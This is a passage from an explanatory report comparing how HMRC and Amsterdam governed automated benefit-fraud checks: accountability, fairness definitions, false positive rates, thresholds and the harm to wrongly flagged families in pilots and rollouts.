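| What they saw | A staffing problem, without a forecast of its effect on families | Results for each group, under several definitions of fairness | No comparison of options made public in the sources above |
| What they measured | Ineligible claims, savings and telephone calls | Wrongly flagged people in each group, investigations and their success rate | Savings, with no results by group in the minister's answer |

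None of the three organisations met all the conditions for assigning the decision soundly. At HMRC, the chief executive answered to Parliament, but staff several levels below him made the decisions. Amsterdam did much better on evidence, but an applicant who objected to its fairness measure would not have learned from the published account which official to ask.

Amsterdam was also less open about the number of needless investigations than about how to divide them between groups. Equalising the false positive share settles only the division, so a city could meet that goal with 50 needless investigations or with 5,000. In Amsterdam the number depended on the threshold of 0.56, for which Lighthouse Reports gives no reason.

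HMRC investigated about 1.5 eligible people for each ineligible one it found. Janet Holroyd, the invented official, would have accepted five. The effect of each check on a family caused the scandal. A ban on stopping payments before checking would have reduced that effect, but a limit on the number of needless checks would not have.

Amsterdam also discovered its mistakes with far less harm to the public than HMRC did. It found its first model's bias in a test that did not affect applicants, and its second model's bias in a pilot that lasted about three months. HMRC stopped payments to 1,411 eligible families in its pilot, then to ten times as many in its rollout, which used a procedure it had never tried. In August 2025, when it was opening only a few hundred cases a week, HMRC could have tested the new procedure on a few hundred cases and waited for the results before increasing the pace.
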